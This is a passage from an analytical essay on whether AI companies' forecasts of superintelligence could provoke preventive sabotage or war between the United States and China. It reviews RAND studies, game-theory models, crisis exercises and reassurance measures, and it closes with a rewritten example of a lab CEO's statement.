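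| What an attack would cost | The attacker must expect to avoid a general war, which could be as bad as the outcome it fears. | Almost none |
| Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable | Leaders may expect either a war or extreme demands from a stronger rival. | Moderate, if the speaker also talks about dominating China |

Burdette and Demelash concluded that the absolute probability of war is low. In their account, leaders "might roll the iron dice" only if they believe that AGI will shift power decisively and permanently, that enemies committed to their destruction will hold that power, that force can prevent this, and that the fighting will not grow into a general war.

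A forecast alone would seldom be enough to prompt an attack, as a hypothetical calculation illustrates. If a leader had a 30 percent chance of holding each of these four beliefs, independently of the others, the chance of holding all four would be about 0.8 percent. A persuasive forecast that doubled the chance of the first belief would raise that to about 1.6 percent. But the beliefs are probably connected, because a leader who thinks AGI is all-powerful may also think that its owner will be merciless, and this would make the danger greater than these figures suggest.

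*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, like its earlier version under a different title, finds that states are more likely to attack to preserve their own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The more likely attacker is therefore a country that already has AGI and sees a rival about to catch up. Because American labs are ahead, that country would probably be the United States.

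A state with AGI could see what the technology did, so it would not need to rely on forecasts, and it might also have better means of attack. A state without AGI would have to act on an uncertain prediction against a rival that was already ahead.

If Burdette and Demelash are right, American companies' claims may matter most for their effect on the US government. Anthropic, in its May 2026 paper, and Treasury Secretary Bessent both stressed how much depends on staying ahead of China. Officials who believe this could be tempted to use force to protect the lead the United States already has.

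Clark concludes that future conflict over AI probably depends on whether national leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that the technology will transform the world. He sees an uncomfortable choice between fully informing policymakers about powerful AI and mostly keeping quiet in the hope that it will bring stability when it arrives.

### How much power, and how quickly?

In his chapter, James Fearon makes the strongest case against a preventive attack over AGI. He argues that AGI would free its owner from the fear of nuclear retaliation only if it made possible either a surprise attack that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them, and he expects neither.

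An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the plan beforehand. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success, because there have been no real attacks of this kind to learn from. The defender could add decoys or make random choices that no machine could predict. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb.

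North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. China also has nuclear weapons, so the United States would be no better able to conquer it even if AGI greatly enlarged the American economy.

Fearon also criticises arguments that assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If it could, he argues, no defence would work against it, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, immediately. Racing to build it would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with it. He uses this reasoning to argue for discussing AGI's limits, but it is also a reason to worry about forecasts that describe superintelligence as limitless.

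Fearon's argument does not rule out serious losses. The cyberweapons that Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine could do great harm without affecting anyone's nuclear missiles. Fearon replies that a nuclear state can resist blackmail over its vital interests by threatening to escalate, but he accepts that AGI could help a country seize or hold territory that its opponent cares less about. He also thinks a war over Taiwan could become a contest over which side will run a greater nuclear risk. Beijing could reasonably fear that American AGI would weaken its position there, even if that AGI could never threaten China's survival.

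Mueller could accept all of this and still worry, because leaders who wrongly believe that a rival is about to gain the power to disarm them may act on that belief. He therefore advises the country in the lead not to oversell what AGI can do for its armed forces. He notes that the US government has fairly little influence over such claims, because companies and individuals have "potent incentives" to encourage investment by overselling it.

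Mueller is still fairly optimistic. Wars between states have been rare over the past 80 years, and leaders dislike knowingly taking large risks. He sees no clear reason for deterrence to work less well over AI unless leaders come to think that AI makes the world much more dangerous. His example of such an exception is Japan, whose leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. Beijing's known conduct, such as its order to stop buying American chips, does not suggest that they feel this way yet.

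Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Kreps thinks the riskiest time is the long period before AGI, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She assumes AGI is 15 to 30 years away and would prefer a shorter, more open race. She hopes that once AGI exists, governments could use it to predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

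Brundage thinks that speed causes much of the danger. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. He argues that competition already leads labs to cut corners. They once held back some models for months, but now often give outside testers only days or weeks. He fears that the military situation could also change within weeks and that a government might strike on incomplete information. He calls this pre-emptive war, but it would be preventive in the sense used here.

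The disagreement between Kreps and Brundage depends partly on how much speed raises the annual risk of a catastrophic miscalculation. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose for illustration that a slow race lasts 20 years and the risk is 2 percent each year, for a total of about 33 percent. A five-year race with the same annual risk has a total risk of about 10 percent, which supports Kreps. If haste raises the annual risk to 10 percent, the five-year total is about 41 percent, which supports Brundage.

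Kreps's argument also holds only if rivals can follow each other's progress through published tests, the size of training runs and similar signs. Recent progress has been fast but less open than that, as OpenAI's unreleased model of September 2026 shows. This combination of speed and secrecy is closer to what Brundage fears than to what Kreps hopes for.

Brundage proposes common safety standards, checks on whether labs follow them, and rewards and penalties ranging from access to chips to, in extreme cases, military action by a coalition. He distinguishes such action from a preventive strike because the coalition would act only against a country that had broken well-defined rules. That distinction would be convincing if China had helped write the rules and could check American labs too, but otherwise China might see little difference.

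### Games and exercises

Root uses game theory to study the race. He starts with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do best by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In his version, the U.S. and Chinese economies would grow the most if the two countries cooperated, but each country sabotages the other.

Some invented payoffs show how this happens. If neither country sabotages the other, each gains 10, and if both do, each gains 5. A country that sabotages alone gains 12, and its victim gains 2. Each country therefore gains more by sabotaging, whether the other refrains (12 instead of 10) or sabotages too (5 instead of 2), so both do it and end up with 5 instead of 10. This result depends on sabotage having few consequences for the saboteur. If a lone saboteur expected retaliation that reduced its gain by 4, it would end up with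 8 and would do better to leave its rival alone and gain 10.

Root then adds repeated rounds, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce. Each makes the rivalry less stable, even repetition, which often helps players to cooperate in other models. The prospects improve when he adds dangers that threaten both countries and build up over time, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. Public warnings about these dangers could therefore have the opposite effect to public promises of dominance.

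*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) studies whether countries would rush to build AGI, not whether they would attack. In its model, two countries simultaneously choose between a careful approach and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk, and exactly one of them gets AGI first.

In an invented example based on this set-up, the winner gains 10 and the other country gains 4. Each has an even chance of winning if both rush or both are careful, but a country that rushes alone has an 80 percent chance. If a rushed programme wins, the added risk from its AGI reduces both countries' gains by 2. Each country can expect 7 if both are careful, but a country that rushes alone can expect 7.2. Both are therefore tempted to rush, and if both do, each can expect only 5.

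If the winner gains only 6, two careful countries can expect 5 each, and one that rushes alone can expect 4, so neither has a reason to break an agreement to be careful. Abraham and colleagues reach the same general result, that cooperation is more stable when the perceived risks outweigh the advantage of being first. A company that exaggerates the prize can therefore make a race harder to avoid, even if nobody considers an attack. This fits the case of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which prompted rival programmes but no sabotage.

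RAND has also run simulated crisis exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Participants face an acute threat to American security or the economy that is also a sign of where AI is heading. Someone playing the national security adviser leads them in discussing what the threat means and how to respond. In the Two Moonshots scenario, players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

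That is what Burdette and Demelash's framework predicts. RAND's Rich Girven reports that his team ran such exercises 52 times in a year, using nine scenarios. Each lasted two hours, and players spent more than 1,400 hours in total, which works out to about 13 people per session. The participants were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. They faced no real retaliation, so they may have been bolder or more careless than a president would be. The exercises are also better evidence of how Americans would respond to China than of how Chinese leaders would respond to an American company.

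### An American plan to rehearse an intervention

Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS, published on 27 August 2026, makes nine recommendations to American policymakers. One is to hold an exercise that explores when and how Washington might step in to block a Chinese AGI project. Another is to prepare to "reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first".

An intervention could range from tighter export limits to military force, and none of the nine recommendations mentions striking Chinese data centres. An exercise could also persuade officials that force would fail, much as planners in 1964 decided against attacking China's nuclear plants. Stokes also recommends diplomacy, including talks with China that cover AGI, and warns against both unmanaged competition and unrealistic hopes of cooperation.

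The intervention would be a response to a Chinese breakthrough. Stokes assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, and does not try to predict when it will arrive. He asks what each government would do at four stages: when both countries are pursuing AGI, when one is on the verge of it, when only one has it, and when both have it. He wants Washington to judge how close China is by tracking the inputs that AGI requires and measuring what the most advanced models can do.

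A Chinese executive's prediction would not satisfy either test. American planners who followed Stokes's advice would want to know about chips and model performance before considering force, and Chinese planners have no obvious reason to trust American executives more. But Stokes also warns that AGI may arrive gradually or unobserved, making the four stages hard to tell apart. Officials might then have to decide whether to act without evidence of a clear breakthrough, and if the measurements were inconclusive, a rival company's boasts could help settle the argument.

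The recommendation to prepare for theft points to a less violent response than an attack. Washington would have a reason to leave the foreign lab running long enough to learn from it, as Beijing would with American labs if it chose to copy their models. If both countries think they can steal AGI soon after the other builds it, each has less reason to destroy the other's project beforehand.

### The Gulf data centre strikes

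In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. The strikes showed that a state was willing and able to attack an American technology company's data centres.

Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres are weak evidence that a state would attack in peacetime to prevent AGI. Like the Allies at Vemork, Iran was already at war, so it did not risk starting one. The data centres provided ordinary computing services to businesses and governments, and destroying them would have done little to delay the most advanced American models, which companies develop mainly in the United States.

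Countries at war have other reasons to attack data centres. Mueller had pointed out the year before that countries could attack AI facilities in a conflict with different causes, such as a war over Taiwan. Either side might hit them to pressure the other's government or weaken its economy and armed forces.

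## Whether AI companies should weigh foreign reactions when they speak

The head of an AI lab chooses what to tell the public about AGI, even though they cannot prevent a war over Taiwan. A boast that attracts investors might also slightly raise the risk of sabotage or war, and most of the people who would suffer have no say in what the company publishes. But labs know things about their technology that governments and the public need to hear, so keeping quiet can do harm too.

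### Who gains from a bold claim

Suppose a bold claim about superintelligence is worth $1 billion to a lab because it attracts investors. Suppose it also raises the chance of a war between the United States and China by one in 10,000, and the war would cost the world $20 trillion. The expected cost of the claim is then $2 billion, twice what the lab gains. But a lab worth $1 trillion that would lose everything in the war bears only $100 million of that expected cost, so it still profits from making the claim.

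These figures are invented, and nobody can measure how one statement affects the chance of war. If the claim raised that chance by only one in 20,000, the expected cost would equal the lab's gain. The weak historical link between statements and attacks suggests the true increase may be even smaller. Even so, a lab that considers only its own profits will ignore most of the risk, because most of the harm would fall on others.

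Companies have gained more than investment from describing AI as a race with China. According to a New Yorker report recounted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". When OpenAI advised the Trump administration on its AI plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

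Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and the author of *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, calls the story of a race towards a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". One of his co-authors gives two reasons in Transformer: the story misrepresents China's priorities, and it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. But in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its lead indefinitely.

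Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, an essay for Palladium magazine, describes how Beijing would reason if it believed the labs. Executives talk about China to influence Washington, but Beijing hears them too. If Chinese leaders accepted that the loser of the race would be permanently subject to the winner, they would want either to catch up or to stop AI development everywhere. American chip controls make catching up harder and so make stopping everyone more attractive. China could try to stop AI development by disrupting the production of advanced chips, much of which takes place in Taiwan. Werner warns that if China took the threat seriously, it might try to seize the island "at any moment".

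The reasoning is sound within its limits, but Werner cites no Chinese official who has argued this way, and an invasion could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. China has also heard American talk of a race for years without clearly being persuaded. Transformer reports that the government's AI+ plan does not mention AGI and that Beijing has not brought the country's computing power under central control, which a state effort to build AGI would require. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise wrote in October, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Critics who say that China is not racing have to accept that talk of a race has not been a self-fulfilling prophecy so far.

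Race talk may already have done some harm within China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which opens with a declaration of a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, and the plan is a government document, but labs had helped to shape it.

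Werner accepts that AI companies might reasonably use talk of a race to alarm American policymakers if Beijing were fully committed to winning and Washington were lagging behind. She did not think this was the case in 2024, when she judged China to be about a year behind.

### The case for speaking

If a lab expected superintelligence within two years and told nobody, its government could not prepare and citizens could not object. People who stand to lose their jobs, or their lives if the technology goes wrong, have a strong claim to know what its developers expect. A private warning to officials would leave the public out, and it might be stolen, because the labs are poorly protected against state hackers. A Chinese spy might believe a confidential briefing more readily than an interview, since the briefing was not meant to impress investors.

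Foreign governments can also interpret silence as concealment, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov did in 1942 when Western journals stopped publishing on uranium. AI companies have made so many forecasts that stopping now would very likely raise questions. Kreps argues that the risk is greatest when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. If so, releasing less information would make that period more dangerous.

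Securities law also limits what AI companies can keep to themselves. American companies that sell shares to the public must disclose the main risks of investing in them, so Anthropic could hardly have left its plan for self-improving AI out of its share filing. But this duty does not require executives to name a date for superintelligence in an interview, let alone promise that the United States will dominate China.

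A credible warning might even lead rivals to negotiate. Werner thinks collaboration becomes more plausible once a danger to the world order is clear. A warning can have this effect only if the danger threatens both countries and the speaker doesn't seem to be using it to keep the other side behind. Amodei's essay of September 2026 described a danger to both countries, but his request for continued chip controls gave Beijing a reason to suspect that he was using it to keep China behind.

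A lab that tones down its forecasts while its competitors keep promising superintelligence may lose investors to them without doing much to reassure Beijing. Joliot objected to Szilard's plan in 1939 partly because a pact would work only if every capable laboratory joined it. But a lab does not need an agreement to drop phrases that give the public no useful information, such as much of the talk about dominance.

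### Clark's dilemma and OpenAI's paper

In his newsletter in October 2025, Jack Clark asked whether it is better to inform policymakers deeply about how powerful AI could change the world or mostly to avoid the subject. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so the question also applies to his own company's forecasts. He expected most people to answer that "keeping people in the dark is crazy", but he did not think this settles the matter, because RAND found that leaders who believe in AGI's power are the most likely to attack.

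The same analysts think the country in the lead is more likely to attack, so a lab has to consider how its words might affect Washington as well as Beijing.

Clark never says which option he would choose. Instead, he discusses making data centres harder to attack, so that leaders who believe in AGI would have less to gain from a strike. Later in the same issue, while reviewing a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, he writes that "people should say what they think", which suggests he leans towards candour.

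His dilemma is also less stark than it seems, because officials can learn things that make an attack less tempting. For example, they may hear that AGI would take years to change an army, or that a sabotaged lab could recover in months. Informing policymakers is most dangerous when they hear only about AI's power.

In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that AI labs should inform governments to reduce their uncertainty about the technology, as nuclear scientists did during the Cold War. They interviewed senior figures in national security, who described this uncertainty as deep. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, said decision-makers were torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

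Some analysts think a country that is behind can wait if AI improves gradually as developers add computing power, but has a much stronger reason to strike first if a small increase in computing power could suddenly give the leader a decisive advantage. A government that believes it has time to respond is less likely to attack.

The paper predicts no dates, but it argues that most of the disagreement about timing is now between two years and ten, and that both are very short for the institutions that manage international security. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own point about having time, because a rival with ten years could build its own models or prepare defences, while a rival with two might feel that it had to act. OpenAI did not keep to the paper's reticence about timing, and seven months later its leaders were openly speaking of AGI's arrival.

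Pruet and colleagues say it is difficult to decide when a country should reveal secret capabilities, and they do not claim that openness is always calming. If AI improves abruptly, accurate information from the labs could make a rival more afraid.

### Reassurance instead of silence

A lab or a government could also try to convince rivals that they would be safe if the United States built AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war especially plausible when a country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its adversaries. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might credibly promise not to engage in "trampling," their term for using AI to threaten another country's survival.

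A rival that fears trampling must believe that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use that advantage to trample others. If an official in Beijing thought each of these had an independent 50 percent chance of being true, the chance of all three would be about 12 percent. Persuading the official that the third had only a 25 percent chance would halve the combined chance to about 6 percent. Patell and Guest therefore think that partial reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack, though not if Beijing were already sure of all three.

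Spending money is a poor way for Washington to show good intentions here. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 50 by dominating China and a restrained one would gain nothing, but a Chinese attack now would leave either with a loss of 10. Washington can make a gesture that costs 5 and persuades Beijing not to attack. A restrained government would make it, because losing 5 is better than losing 10. An aggressive government would have even more reason to, because it would gain 45 instead of losing 10. Beijing would therefore learn nothing from the gesture. In Spence's job-market model, a diploma can identify able workers because they earn it more easily, whereas this gesture is worth more to the kind of government Beijing should fear.

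A penalty that applies only to a government that tramples would work better. If the penalty were 60, an aggressive government would lose 10 by trampling and nothing by refraining, so it would refrain. This would work even though Beijing still could not tell which kind of government it faced.

It is hard to find a large enough penalty for breaking such a promise. A president who breaks a public promise usually loses support among voters and allies, but American voters might not mind a broken promise to China if breaking it had made their country supreme, and other states might no longer be able to punish the United States. Patell and Guest also point out that a country's intentions can change when its leaders change, or when it gets close to gaining great power. Reagan's offer to share missile defences had the same weakness.

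They assess a range of measures, but they write mainly for the US government and do not sort the measures by who could carry them out. The table sorts them that way.

| Measure | Who could take it | What a rival could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic assurances | Government | Whether officials repeat them consistently | They are cheap talk, and later leaders may ignore them |
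| Instructions telling AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty | Companies | The published text and the behaviour of public models | Anyone who holds a model's files can cheaply undo its training |
| Chips that prevent models from having certain abilities | Companies and government | The hardware, once the technology exists | It may take several years to develop |
| A larger role for Congress in decisions to use force | Government | The text of the law | Presidents have often found ways around such laws |
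| Closer oversight of secret weapons programmes | Government | The rules, but not the programmes | New rules might suggest that new weapons are coming |
| AI chips placed abroad as security | Companies, with government approval | Whether the chips are there | The loss might seem trivial to a country with powerful AI |
| Weapons that can fire only after an attack | Government | Little without intrusive inspections | Either side might trick the weapons' sensors |
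| Automatic shutdown of key systems after an American first strike | Government | Little without intrusive inspections | A false alarm could be disastrous |

A law is the easiest of these for a rival to read, but it has to cover the right kind of attack. One past war powers bill applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an AI-enabled first strike, which could take an afternoon and involve no soldiers.

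Placing chips abroad is more promising than it sounds, because American companies could keep using them remotely, while the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked its rivals. To avoid losing the chips, the American government would have to capture them at the same time as it attacked, which is harder than just attacking. Patell and Guest still consider this idea speculative, along with the defensive weapons and the automatic shutdown, and think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of them today. They think each of the more ordinary measures is too weak by itself, but that several together might be enough.

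A lab can decide on its own what instructions to give its models. It could publish a rule that its models must not help any government subjugate another country, announce changes to the rule in advance, and let foreign researchers test the public versions of the models. A rival would still have to worry about models it had never seen, such as the one OpenAI withheld in September 2026. The US government could also buy from a less scrupulous company or train its own models, so a lab can make credible promises only about its own conduct.

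Foreign observers may not distinguish a lab's statements from its government's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, the maker of AlphaGo, to American state power. If Beijing views labs as part of the state, it may also interpret an executive's boast about dominance as American policy, so a lab can alarm China more easily than it can reassure it.

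Only governments can make the most direct promise, which is not to attack each other's AI projects. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally commit to this. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but he sees such promises as a base for further steps.

### One statement, rewritten

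Suppose that at the end of 2026 the chief executive of an American lab plans to publish this invented statement:

> We will have superintelligence by the end of 2028, and it will secure American dominance over China for generations.

A more careful version might be:

> We see a 20 to 40 percent chance that by the end of 2028 our models will do nearly all of our research engineers' work without human help. Our best model now completes half of the software projects that take an engineer two days, and that length has doubled every five months. It still fails at most projects that take weeks. We will publish new results every six months.

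**The probability range** shows the official in Beijing that the lab itself thinks it will probably miss the date. In the original wording, "will" could mean anything from near certainty to salesmanship. Journalists may drop the range, as they dropped Amodei's hedges in September, so it belongs in the same sentence as the date.

**The defined capability**, automated research, replaces "superintelligence", which the official might take to mean an irresistible weapon. The official still has to judge whether automated research would give the United States a decisive advantage. If the official puts that at one in four, the lab's 20 to 40 percent becomes a 5 to 10 percent chance of a decisive advantage, below the 12 percent at which sabotage became worthwhile in the earlier illustration. An official who fully believed the original statement, and gave superintelligence an even chance of bringing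 such an advantage, would estimate 50 percent, which is enough for open attack.

A precise definition is not always reassuring, however. Some people expect automated AI research to turn a small lead into an unbeatable one. An official who thought it had a three in four chance of doing so would infer from the rewritten statement a 15 to 30 percent chance of an unbeatable lead, which is enough to justify sabotage.

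**The evidence** lets the official check the lab's reasoning. If the trend holds, project length would double almost five times in two years, reaching about 11 weeks by the end of 2028. Chinese engineers can test the public models and consider whether handling projects of that length would be enough to automate a research team. The promise of new results every six months also gives the official a reason to wait before doing anything drastic.

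But evidence makes a forecast more believable, and a believable forecast can be more alarming than a boast. An official who dismissed the original as a sales pitch might now raise their estimate of the chance of a decisive advantage from 3 percent to between 5 and 10 percent. The lab should accept this if the forecast is honest, because the official's estimate would then be closer to the truth.

**Leaving out dominance** reduces the loss the official expects. In the earlier illustration, talk of dominance doubled the expected loss and so cut the threshold for sabotage from 12 percent to 6 percent. Most of the 5 to 10 percent range is above the lower threshold, but all of it is below the higher one. The official might therefore approve sabotage after reading the careful forecast only if it still included the claim to dominance.

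This last change is honest only if the lab does not seek dominance. If it does, the rewrite hides what Beijing most needs to know, both from Beijing and from Americans, who would share the risks. The official also should not rely much on the omission, since leaving out a phrase is easy and companies change their message. Zuckerberg promised personal superintelligence for everyone in July 2025, but by August 2026, as Rendall and colleagues note, he was stressing the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals".

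The official can compare the statement with what the lab asks of Washington and what it sells to the armed forces. If these show that the lab wants dominance after all, the official will have little reason to believe its later reassurances. A lab that wants the United States to stay ahead could say so and attach limits, for instance that it wants a one-year lead only until the two countries can inspect each other's largest data centres. Beijing would like this less than silence, but it would have specific terms to negotiate over.
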